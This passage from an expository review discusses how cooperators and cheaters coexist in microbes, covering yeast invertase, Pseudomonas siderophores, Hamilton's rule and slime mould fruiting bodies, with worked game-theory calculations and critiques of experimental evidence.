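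The curve also shows why growth measurements at the two extremes can be misleading. At a cost of 0.004, a rare cooperator has an advantage of about 0.497 and a rare cheater an advantage of about 0.0025. Sasaki and Okada's linear formula would predict 99.5% cooperators from these numbers, but the model gives 31% because the cooperators' advantage is large when they are almost absent and disappears quickly as they spread.

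Adding glucose to the medium makes the private 1% worth less at every ratio, so the cooperators' stable share falls. If the medium gives every cell 0.2 units of glucose and the cost is still 0.004, the share falls from 31% to about 11%. If the medium supplies more than about 0.31 units, cooperators die out.

*Genome-driven evolutionary game theory helps understand the rise of metabolic interdependencies* (Zomorrodi and Segrè, 2017) calculates growth from a model of the chemical reactions in a yeast cell instead of assuming a curve. Zomorrodi and Segrè varied the metabolic burden of making invertase and the fraction of sugar that producers kept. Cheaters took over when the burden was high or producers kept little sugar, cooperators took over when the burden was low and producers kept a lot, and the two types coexisted in between. Adding glucose to the model let cheaters take over throughout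 the range where coexistence had been possible. The calculation is good evidence that the outcomes do not depend on a particular choice of curve, but Zomorrodi and Segrè still had to assume how much sugar producers kept.

### Producers that stop producing

The model assumes that production always places the same burden on cooperators, but ordinary yeast cells adjust their production to the glucose around them. Raj and Saini (2024) explain in *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation* that the gene *SUC2* is active at a low level when cells grow on foods such as glycerol. Small amounts of glucose or fructose, below about 0.1% of the medium, raise its activity to about eight times that level. When glucose is plentiful, the proteins Mig1 and Mig2 switch the gene off.

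A wild-type cell therefore makes invertase when sugar is scarce but stops when its neighbours or the medium already supply enough. Gore and his colleagues called this behaviour facultative cheating, and it resembles the best response in the snowdrift game. Unlike a strain that has lost *SUC2*, a cell that has stopped making invertase can start again when glucose runs low.

This conditional tactic makes it harder to measure how common cheating is. A genetic test would count every cell with *SUC2* as a cooperator, even if it was not making invertase at the time. If 30% of the cells in a culture carry the gene, the share making the enzyme at any one time could be much smaller.

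The control is also imperfect because it responds to glucose, not sucrose. In MacLean and colleagues' mathematical model of yeast growth, producers kept using resources to make invertase after the sucrose it digests had run out.

### Which game are the yeast playing?

Five years before the coexistence experiment, Greig and Travisano (2004), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma and polymorphism in yeast SUC genes*, interpreted invertase production as a prisoner's dilemma. They grew a producer with a cheater whose *SUC2* gene had been deleted. The cheater did worse than the producer in sparse populations but better in dense ones. They proposed that selection for cheating explained why natural yeast strains differ in the number and activity of their *SUC* genes. Cheating and cooperation would succeed at different times and places, so neither would eliminate the other.

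Koschwanez and colleagues reported the same effect of density on solid medium. At low density, most cheaters are too far from a producer to use its sugar, while producers can use some of their own. At high density, cheaters have enough producers nearby to get sugar without the burden of producing it.

These results fit a prisoner's dilemma only in crowded populations. Gore and his colleagues found that rare producers increased even in well-mixed cultures, which would not happen in a prisoner's dilemma. The snowdrift game therefore describes their experiment better. The same yeast could still be in a prisoner's dilemma under other conditions, such as in a medium with enough added glucose.

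Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or “When not to think cooperation”*, argue that the argument over games began from a mistaken assumption. The replicator dynamics assume that types would grow equally fast if it were not for the game. In a medium that contains only sucrose, however, producers grow faster than non-producers when both are rare, because they can use the sugar that they keep. Tarnita and Traulsen would start instead from the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use to model competing species. These track the number of cooperators, *n*₁, and cheaters, *n*₂:

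d*n*₁/d*t* = *n*₁(*r*₁ + *a*₁₁*n*₁ + *a*₁₂*n*₂)

d*n*₂/d*t* = *n*₂(*r*₂ + *a*₂₁*n*₁ + *a*₂₂*n*₂).

Here *r* is how fast each type grows when both are rare, and each *a* is the effect of one type on its own growth or the other's. In Tarnita and Traulsen's example, *a*₁₁ = −3, *a*₁₂ = −5, *a*₂₁ = 1 and *a*₂₂ = −4. These effects have the same ranking as the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma. If both types have *r* = 1, a population of cheaters settles at *n*₂ = 1/4. Rare cooperators then grow at a rate of 1 − 5/4 = −1/4, so they cannot invade.

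If cooperators instead have *r*₁ = 2, a rare cooperator grows at 2 − 5/4, which is positive. The two types then coexist with 37.5% cooperators. In this example, any *r*₁ above 1.25 prevents cheaters from taking over.

The disagreement over the yeast experiment is more about names than predictions. Gore and his colleagues' model already includes the sugar that a rare cooperator keeps, and it predicts coexistence for the same reason. Tarnita and Traulsen's objection applies more strongly to anyone who calls invertase a public good that is a burden to produce and concludes, without measuring growth, that cheaters must win.

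### Are there cheaters in the wild?

MacLean and colleagues wrote that about 10% of yeast strains do not secrete invertase. If these strains live among producers and use the producers' sugar, the two groups might form a natural mixture of cheaters and cooperators.

Bozdag and Greig (2014), in *The genetics of a putative social trait in natural populations of yeast*, reject this interpretation, although Greig had helped to propose it ten years earlier. They point out that an earlier survey found 11 non-producers among 91 strains, but five of these came from olive processing and two from human faeces, where there is little sucrose and invertase would be of little use. Two others are better candidates for cheaters because they came from wine, which also contained many producers.

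Bozdag and Greig then tested 110 strains from natural habitats. Eighty came from oak and maple trees and belonged to *Saccharomyces paradoxus*, a wild relative of baker's yeast that people do not use in fermentation. The other 30 were baker's yeast from apparently natural sources, including 15 from primeval forests in China. All 110 made invertase, and each made more than the standard laboratory cooperator. If 10% of wild strains were non-producers, the chance of finding none among 110 independent samples would be about one in 100,000.

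Some of the strains were closely related, so they were not fully independent, and most habitats other than oak and maple contributed only a few strains. Rare cheaters could have been missed. The 10% figure combines strains from very different environments, so it should not be treated as the natural equilibrium share of cheaters.

Bozdag and Greig found variation in gene number only in three strains from palm nectar, which each carried four *SUC* genes instead of one. Nectar is rich in sucrose, so they favoured adaptation to the local food supply as the explanation. They were cautious because the three strains were close relatives and may have inherited the extra genes from a common ancestor.

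The laboratory experiments still show that a cheater and a cooperator can coexist once both are present. Under West and colleagues' definition, invertase production counts as cooperation only if it evolved because it benefits neighbouring cells, and the experiments do not show that it did.

### Mixtures that yield more than pure cooperators

MacLean and colleagues spread different mixtures of producers and non-producers on agar plates containing 2% sucrose and counted the cells after the sugar had run out. The final population was largest when both strains were present, whereas in the snowdrift game a population does best when everyone cooperates.

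Their mathematical model suggests that non-producers could help the population use sugar more efficiently. When nearly all cells make invertase, they release a large burst of glucose. Yeast respond by growing quickly, but they produce fewer new cells from each unit of glucose. Replacing some producers with non-producers makes the burst smaller and longer, which reduces this waste. If producers become too rare, most cells have to take in whole sucrose, which is also inefficient.

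In the snowdrift game, a small inefficiency can change the best mixture of cooperators and cheaters. With a benefit of 4 and a cost of 2, a pair with one cheater gets the same total payoff as a pair with none. If some inefficiency lowers each player's payoff in an all-cooperator pair from 3 to 2.5, the mixed pair has the higher total. The population's average payoff is then highest with 86% cooperators.

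However, selection would push the population past the mixture with the highest average payoff. With these payoffs, cheaters keep increasing until cooperators fall to 57%, where the average payoff is 2.29, below the maximum of 2.57. In MacLean and colleagues' model, the mixture with the highest yield also differed from the one in which both types were equally fit, but the model predicted that the stable mixture would still yield more than producers alone.

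The model required three conditions for mixtures to yield more:

- Cells must use sugar less efficiently when it is abundant.
- Production must be costly and poorly matched to the amount of sucrose left.
- The strains must be at least partly separated in space.

Removing any one of these conditions made pure producers the most productive population. MacLean and colleagues tested two of them. The advantage of mixtures disappeared at a very low sucrose concentration (0.01%), where yeast waste little sugar, and in vigorously shaken flasks, where the strains mix thoroughly. They had no practical way to make yeast match invertase production to sucrose, so the evidence for that condition comes only from the model.

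On the agar plates, the estimated stable share of producers was 38% when the strains were well mixed and 46% when they grew in separate patches. Producers benefit from separation because more of their sugar reaches other producers. Gore and his colleagues' simpler model predicts a share below 2% when its cost parameter is set to the 4% that MacLean and colleagues measured. Its constants evidently do not carry over from shaken liquid to agar, or from one strain to another.

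MacLean and colleagues' non-producers could grow on sucrose without producers, at 0.46 doublings an hour compared with 0.56 for producers. This may be important, because cheaters in the simpler model do not grow at all without cooperators.

Total population size can be a poor guide to how many cheaters a yeast culture contains. In experiments by Sanchez and Gore, mixed cultures could settle at nine cheaters to one cooperator. According to Technology Networks' *Cheaters lessen colony survival under stress in yeast experiment*, these cultures had about the same total population as pure cooperators but coped much worse when conditions suddenly deteriorated.

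MacLean and colleagues questioned whether the labels "cheater" and "cooperator" make sense when adding producers reduces everyone's growth. Non-producers still benefit from sugar that others use resources to release, so they are still cheaters in the sense used for other organisms. But removing them would not necessarily make the population more productive.

### Evolving to keep more sugar

In Gore and his colleagues' model, the cooperators' share is very sensitive to how much of their sugar they keep. With a cost of cooperation of 0.004, raising the fraction they keep from 1% to 2% increases their stable share from 31% to 72%. If they keep more than about 2.6%, they take over. Mutations that let cooperators keep slightly more of their sugar could therefore greatly increase their share.

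Raj and Saini's experiment suggests that such mutations can arise quickly. They started six cultures in 0.2% sucrose with equal numbers of cheaters and cooperators. After one day, the ratio of cooperators to cheaters was about 3 to 7. The researchers moved 1% of each culture to fresh medium every day for about 200 generations. By the end, the ratio was about 7 to 3, and cooperators had increased in all six cultures.

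Genome sequencing showed that the evolved cooperators in every culture had extra copies of regions containing genes for sugar transporters, the proteins that carry glucose and fructose into the cell. Those from three of the six cultures also had an extra copy of the region containing *SUC2*. Raj and Saini concluded that the cooperators had probably become better at capturing the sugar they released. Cooperators did not consistently increase in control cultures grown on fructose or on a mixture of glucose and fructose, and they increased only slightly in some grown on glucose.

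This explanation is plausible, but Raj and Saini inferred greater privatization from the genes and did not measure how much sugar each cell kept. Better transporters could also help a cell take up sugar that other cells had released. The evolved cooperators grew no faster than their ancestors when grown alone in sucrose, so their improvement appeared only in competition.

The change probably did not evolve as a defence against cheaters either. Raj and Saini let cooperators evolve alone in sucrose for the same number of generations and then tested them against the original cheaters. After a day, these cooperators made up about half of the mixture, a share statistically indistinguishable from that of cooperators that had evolved alongside cheaters. Capturing more sugar seems to help yeast on sucrose whether or not cheaters are present, and resistance to cheating may be a by-product.

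The final 70% may not be a stable share. All six cultures began at the same ratio, so the experiment did not test whether the evolved cooperators and the cheaters could each increase when rare. Cooperators might also have kept rising if they had gained more transporter mutations.

### Cheaters that attach to cooperators

Zorrilla González and Travisano (2026), in *Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis*, studied a different yeast in which the shared benefit is rapid sinking rather than sugar. Cooperators, called Snowflakes, form clusters of many cells that settle quickly to the bottom of a tube, but clustering makes them grow more slowly than single cells. The cheaters, called Co-Unis, are single cells that settle poorly alone but can attach to Snowflake clusters and sink with them.

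Each day, the researchers let a sample of the culture settle for seven minutes and transferred only the bottom layer to fresh medium. To vary how often cheaters met clusters, they let some cultures settle at full density and diluted others to 75%, 50% or 25% of it. The experiment ran for 15 transfers, or about 60 generations.

Cheaters declined relative to cooperators at every density, and faster in the more dilute cultures. In a separate test, the researchers compared the numbers of each type before and after settling. Fewer cheaters reached the bottom at low density, while dilution made little difference to the Snowflakes. This supports the explanation that cheaters in sparse cultures met too few clusters to attach to. Sparse conditions also hurt the invertase cheaters on plates, because they were farther from the nearest source of sugar.

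Zorrilla González and Travisano interpret their results as evidence that density affects the ratio at which cheaters and cooperators stably coexist. They fitted curves to data from the 15 transfers and extended them to estimate where the decline in cheaters would stop. The projected ratio of cheaters to cooperators was higher at higher densities. But the researchers describe these projections as heuristic, and they did not follow any of the cultures until the ratio settled. A slow takeover by cooperators could look similar over 15 transfers. A stronger test would be to start some cultures with very few cheaters and see whether the cheaters increased.

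The projected ratios also do not give the cheaters' share of all cells. The researchers counted each Snowflake cluster as one unit, because clusters settle and reproduce whole, but they counted each Co-Uni cell separately. Even if Co-Unis greatly outnumber clusters, their share of the cells could be much smaller than their share of the units counted.

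## Iron-scavenging bacteria, relatedness and spatial structure

Most bacteria need iron, but much of the iron around them is insoluble, and an infected animal keeps its iron bound to proteins. Many species therefore secrete siderophores, small molecules that bind iron and carry it into cells. *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that lives in soil and water and can infect people, makes a siderophore called pyoverdine.

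Bacteria use different genes to make pyoverdine and to absorb it through its receptor, so a mutant can stop making pyoverdine but still absorb it. The mutant then takes up iron captured by its neighbours' pyoverdine without using resources to make its own. Its receptor must match the neighbours' pyoverdine, because different strains make slightly different pyoverdines.

In 2004, Ashleigh Griffin, Stuart West and Angus Buckling tested whether pyoverdine is a public good. When iron was plentiful, a mutant that made no pyoverdine outgrew the normal strain, so making pyoverdine reduces growth. When iron was scarce, cultures containing producers became denser than cultures without them, and the mutant grew better beside producers than alone.

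Sexton and Schuster (2017), in *Nutrient limitation determines the fitness of cheaters in bacterial siderophore cooperation*, found that making pyoverdine slows growth only when cells are short of carbon or nitrogen, which they need to build it. Non-producers spread to high frequency among producers when carbon was limiting but not when phosphorus was.

### Relatedness and Hamilton's rule

The biologist William Hamilton showed in 1964 that a costly form of help can spread if those who receive it tend to carry the gene for it too. Relatedness, *r*, measures this tendency relative to chance. Suppose 90% of a population are cooperators. A cooperator with random partners would meet other cooperators 90% of the time. If it meets them 95% of the time, which is halfway between 90% and 100%, then *r* = 0.5. Relatedness usually comes from family ties, but anything that brings carriers of the gene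 together raises *r*.

Let *x* be the cooperators' share of the population, *b* the benefit a cooperator gives its partner and *c* the cost. A cooperator's partner cooperates with probability *r* + (1 − *r*)*x*, and a cheater's partner cooperates with probability (1 − *r*)*x*. The average payoffs are

*f*_C = *b*[*r* + (1 − *r*)*x*] − *c*

*f*_D = *b*(1 − *r*)*x*.

Subtracting the second from the first leaves

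*f*_C − *f*_D = *rb* − *c*.

Under Hamilton's rule, cooperators spread if *rb* > *c*, where *r* is relatedness, *b* is the fitness the recipient gains and *c* is the fitness the cooperator loses. With *b* = 4 and *c* = 2, cooperators spread only if relatedness is above 0.5. Their net advantage, *rb* − *c*, is 0.4 at *r* = 0.6 and −0.4 at *r* = 0.4.

The result does not depend on *x*, the cooperators' share of the population. At *r* = 0.6, cooperators have the same advantage whether they make up 1% of the population or 99%, so they keep increasing until the cheaters are gone. When the fitness effects of cooperation add up, relatedness determines which type takes over but cannot produce a stable mixture. Coexistence requires something else that makes cooperators' advantage shrink as they become more common.

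### Competition between relatives

Hamilton's rule in this form assumes that the relatives a cooperator helps do not compete with one another for places in the next generation. If they do, helping one relative takes some of those places from others. Griffin and her colleagues designed an experiment to separate the effect of this competition from that of relatedness.

Each population consisted of 12 tubes of iron-poor medium and began with equal numbers of producers and non-producers. In the high-relatedness treatments, a single clone founded each tube, so all its cells were of one type. In the low-relatedness treatments, two clones founded each tube. After the first round the researchers picked these clones at random, so about half of a cell's neighbours belonged to its own clone and relatedness was about 0.5.

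The researchers also varied the scale of competition. Under global competition, they pooled all 12 tubes before picking the founders of the next round, so denser tubes supplied more of them. Under local competition, every tube supplied the same number. Suppose there are six tubes of pure producers and six of pure non-producers, and the producers grow three times as dense. Global competition raises producers from 50% to 75% in one round, while local competition leaves them at 50% despite their extra growth.

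After six rounds, or about 42 generations, producers did better under high relatedness and under global competition. Relatedness made less difference when competition was local. The two factors and their interaction explained 94% of the variation in the producers' share. Producers increased significantly in only one of the four treatments, non-producers increased in two, and there was no significant change in the fourth.

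Every population began with equal proportions of the two types, so the experiment did not test whether either type could increase when rare. It does show that helping relatives may not be enough when those relatives are also the main competitors. *Resource supply and the evolution of public-goods cooperation in bacteria* similarly reports that more food reduced the producers' disadvantage within a mixed population, but they did not outgrow non-producers at any food level.

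### When cheating pays less as it spreads

When cheaters are rare, they have many producers to exploit, but producers also benefit from having more producers around them. *Frequency Dependence and Cooperation* (Ross-Gillespie, Gardner and colleagues, 2007) showed that these two effects cancel in the simplest case, so cheaters gain no relative advantage from being rare. It also identified two ways in which cheaters' relative fitness can fall as they spread.

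One involves a cost that multiplies growth instead of being subtracted from it. In one of their examples, growth is proportional to the amount of public good around a cell, and producing the good cuts the cell's growth in half. With cheaters at a share *p*, the two types' fitnesses are

cheater's fitness = (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*)

cooperator's fitness = ½[*r* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*)].

Here *r* covers both relatives that live nearby and any public good that a producer keeps for itself. If *r* is zero, cheaters always grow twice as fast as cooperators and take over. If *r* is between 0 and 0.5, the two fitnesses are equal when the cheaters' share is

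*p*\* = (1 − 2*r*)/(1 − *r*).

| Relatedness *r* | Cheaters at equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 89% |
| 0.25 | 67% |
| 0.4 | 33% |
| 0.5 or more | 0% |

The mixture is stable because cooperators lose less growth as cheaters become more common, while the extra public good they get from their relatives stays the same. Cooperating halves a cell's growth, which is a large loss when the public good is abundant but a smaller one when cheaters have made it scarce. Cheaters are the majority when *r* is below one-third, which is two-thirds of the range that allows coexistence.

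According to *Crystal toxins and the volunteer's dilemma in bacteria*, selection does not depend on frequency if the effects on fitness are linear or the trait affects fitness only weakly. Many mutations in animals change behaviour only slightly, so frequency dependence almost disappears. In a bacterium, a single mutation can switch off production of a public good entirely, so frequency dependence should be more common in microbes.

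The other way depends on how long a population keeps growing. Producers make iron available, so cells in a culture with more producers divide more times before growth stops. If cheaters grow faster than producers by a margin *m*, and growth lasts for a time *T*, the ratio of cheaters to producers grows by a factor of e^(*mT*). With *m* = 0.1, the ratio doubles if growth lasts 7 units of time but rises by only 22% if it lasts 2.

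This mechanism cannot maintain a mixture by itself. As cheaters become common and growth shortens, the multiplier falls towards 1 but never below it, so cheaters would keep gaining, though more slowly.

Ross-Gillespie and her colleagues tested the mechanism with three pairs of *P. aeruginosa* strains, each pairing a producer with a non-producer, the cheater. They shook the cultures to prevent relatives from clustering and started them at ratios from about one cheater per 1,000 producers to 100 cheaters per producer. After 24 hours, the cultures that began with the most cheaters had about a tenth as many cells as those that began with the fewest. In all three pairs, the cheaters' relative fitness fell as their starting share rose. As the researchers had predicted, this decline was weaker when they stopped one pair's cultures after 6 hours instead of 24.

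A stable mixture requires cheaters to do worse than producers when cheaters are common, and they did significantly worse in only one of the three pairs. In the other two, common cheaters did at least as well as producers, which suggests that they would slowly take over. Shorter growth cannot put cheaters at a disadvantage, so the result in the first pair needs some further explanation. The cheater in that pair came from a line that researchers had exposed to ultraviolet light, which may have caused other harmful mutations.

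Ross-Gillespie and colleagues counted at least 12 studies, covering seven microbial species, in which cheaters did worse as they became more common. This declining advantage alone does not show that the mixtures were stable.

### Clustering in space

Researchers can set relatedness in the laboratory by choosing which cells start each culture, but in nature it often depends on how far cells move. Rolf Kümmerli and his colleagues grew *P. aeruginosa* in increasingly thick media and reported in 2009 that thicker media limited the movement of the bacteria and the spread of their siderophores. Producers did better relative to non-producers as the medium thickened, presumably because more of their pyoverdine reached the producers themselves, which is privatization, and their descendants, which is an effect of relatedness.

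Staying put also forces relatives to compete for the same space and food, as they did in Griffin's local-competition treatments. *Shearing in flow environment promotes evolution of social behavior in microbial populations* describes how dispersing in groups can reduce this competition. Relatives that break away as a group stay together but compete less with the relatives they left behind. Theory and another experiment by Kümmerli and his colleagues suggest this favours cooperation.

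Clustering can protect cooperators in a simple model of the prisoner's dilemma. Individuals on a square grid each play with their four neighbours and copy neighbours that do better. In each encounter, a cooperator gives its neighbour *b* = 4 and loses *c* = 1. Along a straight border between cooperators and cheaters, a cooperator has three cooperating neighbours and gets 3 × 4 − 4 × 1 = 8. The cheater across the border has only one cooperating neighbour and gets 4, so it switches to cooperating and the cooperators' area grows. In a well-mixed population with the same payoffs, cheaters would take over.

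A cheater surrounded by cooperators would get 16, so cheating can also spread from inside a cluster. Martin Nowak and Robert May found in 1992 that cooperators and cheaters on a grid could persist together indefinitely, in patches that kept changing shape. This is consistent with the result that a fixed relatedness cannot maintain a mixture, because how often cooperators on a grid meet one another changes as the patches grow and break up.

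In the snowdrift game, cooperators and cheaters can coexist without clustering because rare cooperators do better than cheaters. On a grid, that advantage can disappear. Let *b* = 4 and *c* = 3.5. In a well-mixed population, a lone cooperator gets 0.5 from each encounter, while cheaters almost always meet one another and get nothing. Cooperators therefore increase until they make up 22% of the population. On the grid, a lone cooperator gets 4 × 0.5 = 2, but each of its four neighbours gets 4 from the snow the cooperator clears, so the cheaters replace it.

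Cheaters can still do better than cooperators where a cluster's edge is uneven. With these payoffs, a cheater that touches two cooperators gets 8, while a cooperator with three cooperating neighbours and one cheating neighbour gets 7.25. Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli simulated the snowdrift game on grids in 2004 and found fewer cooperators than in well-mixed populations over a wide range of payoffs. Cooperators disappeared when cooperating took a lot of effort relative to the benefit, but spatial structure could help them when it took little.

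### Non-producers in soil and ponds

Laboratory cheaters usually compete with their parent strain in a medium that makes pyoverdine essential. *Siderophore cheating and cheating resistance shape competition for iron* (Butaitė, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2017) tested whether cheating also occurs in natural communities, using 315 *Pseudomonas* isolates from eight soil and eight pond communities on a university campus in Zurich. The study classed an isolate as a non-producer if it made less than 5% as much pyoverdine as laboratory reference strains.

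Isolates that made no pyoverdine accounted for 8.9% of the total and appeared in 14 of the 16 communities. The other isolates ranged from low to very high production, so the line between cheater and cooperator was less clear than in laboratory experiments. A strain that makes some pyoverdine could still exploit a neighbour that makes more.

The researchers then tested eight non-producers in iron-poor medium. Each competed separately against two producers from its own community, one whose pyoverdine it could use and one whose pyoverdine it could not.

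| Condition | Result for the eight non-producers |
|---|---|
| Growing alone | Grew worse than the producers |
| Against a producer with usable pyoverdine | Won in 4 of 8 pairings |
| Against a producer with unusable pyoverdine | Lost in all 8 pairings |

The four non-producers that won meet the usual test for cheating, because they did poorly alone but outgrew producers whose pyoverdine they could use. The other four losses show that a strain can benefit from a public good without outgrowing the strain that makes it. Unusable pyoverdine hurt non-producers by binding iron that they might otherwise have obtained.

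The 8.9% figure therefore does not measure the share of cheaters, because some non-producers may not cheat on any of their neighbours and some low producers may cheat. The study also sampled each community only once, so it does not show whether the proportions were stable. Non-producers can be much more common elsewhere. Butaitė and colleagues cite a survey of marine *Vibrio* bacteria in which 60% of strains made no siderophore.

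Differences in pyoverdine could help several types coexist. Butaitė and her colleagues describe a laboratory community with a non-producer, a producer it could exploit and a producer it could not. The non-producer outcompeted the first producer but lost to the second, and no strain won overall. Their soil and pond communities contained both kinds of producer, so the same process could operate there, but the researchers tested only pairs of strains.

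### Losses during lung infections

Cheating can also affect infections. In *Cooperation and virulence in acute Pseudomonas aeruginosa infections*, researchers injected waxmoth larvae with producers, non-producers or both. Non-producers grew faster in mixed infections than alone, while producers grew more slowly. Producers alone killed the larvae after 12 hours on average, two hours sooner than non-producers alone. Mixed infections fell in between.

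The best long-term evidence comes from people with cystic fibrosis, a genetic disease that fills the lungs with thick mucus. *P. aeruginosa* can live in this mucus for decades. *Long-term social dynamics drive loss of function in pathogenic bacteria* (Andersen, Marvig and colleagues, 2015) found that the bacteria often stopped making siderophores during infection but could still absorb those made by others. They lost the receptor that absorbs siderophores only after the producers had disappeared.

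*Privatisation rescues function following loss of cooperation* extended this work to 551 bacterial genomes from 64 Danish patients. In 25 of 45 lineages, some isolates made at least 30% more pyoverdine than the lineage had at first. Non-producers later appeared in eight of the 24 lineages with such an increase that could be compared, and in four of the 21 without one. Higher production may give cheaters more to gain by stopping, but only 12 lineages in this comparison had non-producers.

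Non-producers appeared 14 times without replacing the producers while sampling continued. These cases could be stable mixtures or slow takeovers. In eight other cases, the researchers found no more producers, but some of these apparent takeovers may have been incomplete, because the researchers collected only one to eight colonies at a time. If 10% of the bacteria were still producers, a random sample of eight colonies would miss them 43% of the time. Three lineages of one widespread strain kept making pyoverdine for more than 30 years.

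*Microbial Primer*, a review that Griffin co-wrote, suggests that cheaters succeed in the lung because relatedness there is low. Relatedness here means similarity at the gene for the behaviour, compared with the population in which the bacteria compete. It can therefore be low even though a single strain usually dominates each infection and its cells share a recent ancestor. When a mutant loses pyoverdine production and mixes with the rest of the strain, producers meet one another little more often than they would by chance, however similar the cells' other genes are.

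### Did the bacteria still need pyoverdine?

Bacteria might stop making pyoverdine because they no longer need it, rather than because cheating benefits them. Diseased lungs may release iron in other forms, and *Building the microbiome in health and disease* suggests that secreted molecules may be useful early in an infection but unnecessary once they have altered the lung. *Gene Loss and Acquisition in Lineages of Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (Gabrielaite, Johansen and colleagues, 2020) interprets the loss of many genes during infection as adaptation to the patient, partly because it helps the bacteria evade the immune system.

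In *Loss of Social Behaviours in Populations of Pseudomonas aeruginosa Infecting Lungs*, Jiricny, Molin and colleagues (2014) measured three secreted products that help bacteria obtain nutrients, and found that bacteria from longer infections made less of all three. Either cheating or disuse could explain this decline. The order in which the bacteria lost production and then the receptor favours cheating, because if disuse were the cause, the receptor would also have been useless and not worth keeping until producers disappeared.

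The bacteria's other sources of iron provide a second test. *P. aeruginosa* can also absorb haem, the iron-containing part of haemoglobin, directly through a different receptor, without releasing anything a neighbour could exploit. *Privatisation rescues function following loss of cooperation* reports that mutations increasing haem uptake arose independently 16 times. In 15 of these cases, pyoverdine was no longer available from any nearby cell. Lineages that kept making pyoverdine did not acquire these mutations even after 30 years, so the age of the infection does not easily explain the mutations.

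Taking up more haem can be harmful, because too much iron is toxic. In the laboratory, one of these mutations improved growth at a haem concentration of 2.5 micromolar but reduced it at 5 and 10. This could explain why bacteria with a working supply of pyoverdine did not acquire the mutations.

The haem mutations show that bacteria without pyoverdine were still short of iron, but not why they stopped producing it. *Microbial Primer* therefore goes too far in concluding that the haem evidence eliminates the explanation that the bacteria no longer needed to scavenge iron. The 16 cases also came from only a few strains, so they are less independent than cases from 16 unrelated strains would be. The receptor evidence is more direct, but it shows only that non-producers used pyoverdine, and half of the soil and pond non-producers used it without outgrowing the producer. Cheating better explains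 the order of the losses, but a direct test would compare how fast producers and non-producers from the same patient grow when cultured together under lung-like conditions.

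## Slime moulds and fungi that build shared fruiting bodies

Cheaters in the slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* exploit cells that die, rather than substances that other cells release, as yeast and *Pseudomonas* cheaters do. This species lives in soil as single-celled amoebae that eat bacteria. When food runs out, up to hundreds of thousands of amoebae gather into a small slug. The slug then turns into a fruiting body, which is a thin stalk with a ball of spores on top. Between a fifth and a quarter of the cells die to form the stalk. The rest become spores, which can survive without food and grow again if they reach a better place.

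The stalk is a public good because it helps disperse every spore above it. If all the cells belong to one clone (genetically identical descendants of a single cell), the spores carry the same genes as the cells that died forming the stalk. But a fruiting body can contain several clones, and each would leave more spores if the others supplied the stalk. Suppose two clones with 50 cells each form a fruiting body, and the stalk needs 20 cells. If each clone supplies 10, each leaves 40 spores. If one supplies none, it leaves 50 and the other leaves 30.

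In 2000, Joan Strassmann, Yong Zhu and David Queller mixed clones from a wild population and used genetic markers to tell their cells apart. In half of the mixtures, one clone took more than its share of the spores, according to Genome Biology's *This amoeba is a cheater* (2000). The most successful clones did not make extra spores when they fruited alone, so their advantage depended on having a partner. But one round of fruiting does not show whether these clones would eventually replace the others.

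### Obligate and facultative cheaters

An obligate cheater cannot form a working fruiting body without cooperators, so if it took over, no cells would be left to build stalks. A facultative cheater takes more than its share in a mixture but fruits normally on its own, because its cells cooperate with one another. The population would still fruit if a facultative cheater replaced every other clone.

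In 2008, Lorenzo Santorelli and his colleagues searched the slime mould's genome and found more than 100 genes in which mutations cause cheating. According to WashU's *Cheating — and getting away with it*, they kept only mutants that could fruit alone, so their search would have missed obligate cheaters, which cannot. With so many genes involved, some cheaters in the wild might be there because new mutations keep producing them, not because they coexist stably with cooperators.

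### Can obligate cheaters spread in the wild?

One obligate cheater lacks a working copy of the gene *fbxA* and makes few or no spores on its own. Gilbert, Foster and colleagues (2007) asked in *High relatedness maintains multicellular cooperation in a social amoeba* whether wild clones mix often enough for such a mutant to spread.

In the laboratory, the mutant took more than its share of the spores at every ratio Gilbert and colleagues tested, even when it made up 75% of the cells. Fruiting bodies with more mutants produced fewer spores in total. If cells mixed at random, this loss would affect mutants and normal cells alike, so the mutant would keep spreading until it made up at least 75% of the cells.

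When relatedness is high, most of a cell's neighbours belong to its own clone, so mutants bear more of the loss themselves. The researchers estimated the mutant's fitness by multiplying its advantage within a fruiting body by the number of spores the fruiting body produced. This fell below the fitness of normal cells when relatedness was above about 0.25, which would stop the mutant from invading.

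Relatedness in the wild was far higher. The researchers collected 88 fruiting bodies from deer dung in Virginia and found that 77% contained a single clone, which put relatedness at 0.86 or more. They then tested individual spores from 75 other fruiting bodies and found that 92% of those fruiting bodies contained a single clone, with an average relatedness of 0.975.

A short calculation shows how strongly this works against cheaters. If a quarter of cells normally die in the stalk, a cheater that avoids the stalk raises its chance of becoming a spore from 75% to 100%, a gain of one-third. It gets this gain only in mixed fruiting bodies. Let *m* be the share of fruiting bodies that are mixed, and *k* the fraction of its spores that the cheater loses when it fruits alone. The cheater spreads if

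*m*/3 > (1 − *m*)*k*.

If 8% of fruiting bodies are mixed, a cheater can spread only if it loses less than about 3% of its spores when alone. If 23% are mixed, the limit rises to 10%. Gilbert and colleagues put the limit at about 17% after allowing for sampling error. The *fbxA* mutant loses nearly all its spores when alone, so it should not spread in the wild. A facultative cheater that fruits almost normally when alone could spread.

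The researchers also grew 3,316 spores from 95 wild fruiting bodies, and every one developed normally. Spores from the same fruiting body usually belong to the same clone, so the effective sample size is closer to 95 than to 3,316. If 3% of wild fruiting bodies had contained cheaters, a sample of 95 would have included none of them about 6% of the time. Still, Medina, Larsen and colleagues (2024) reported in *In the social amoeba Dictyostelium discoideum, shortened stalks may limit obligate cheater success* that nobody had yet found an obligate cheater of this kind in nature. They also found that fruiting bodies containing obligate cheaters had shorter stalks and dispersed their spores less well, so these cheaters are at a disadvantage even when they have cooperators to exploit.

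### Cheating nuclei in a mould

Obligate cheaters spread when experimenters keep relatedness low. *High relatedness is necessary and sufficient* reports that slime moulds evolving at low relatedness produced cheating mutants that could have destroyed fruiting altogether. *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters* (Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen, 2016) compared low and high relatedness in the mould *Neurospora crassa*.

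This mould grows as a network of filaments. Filaments from different individuals can fuse, and cell nuclei can then move through the shared network. A nucleus cheats if it contributes less to the network's growth but gets into more of the spores.

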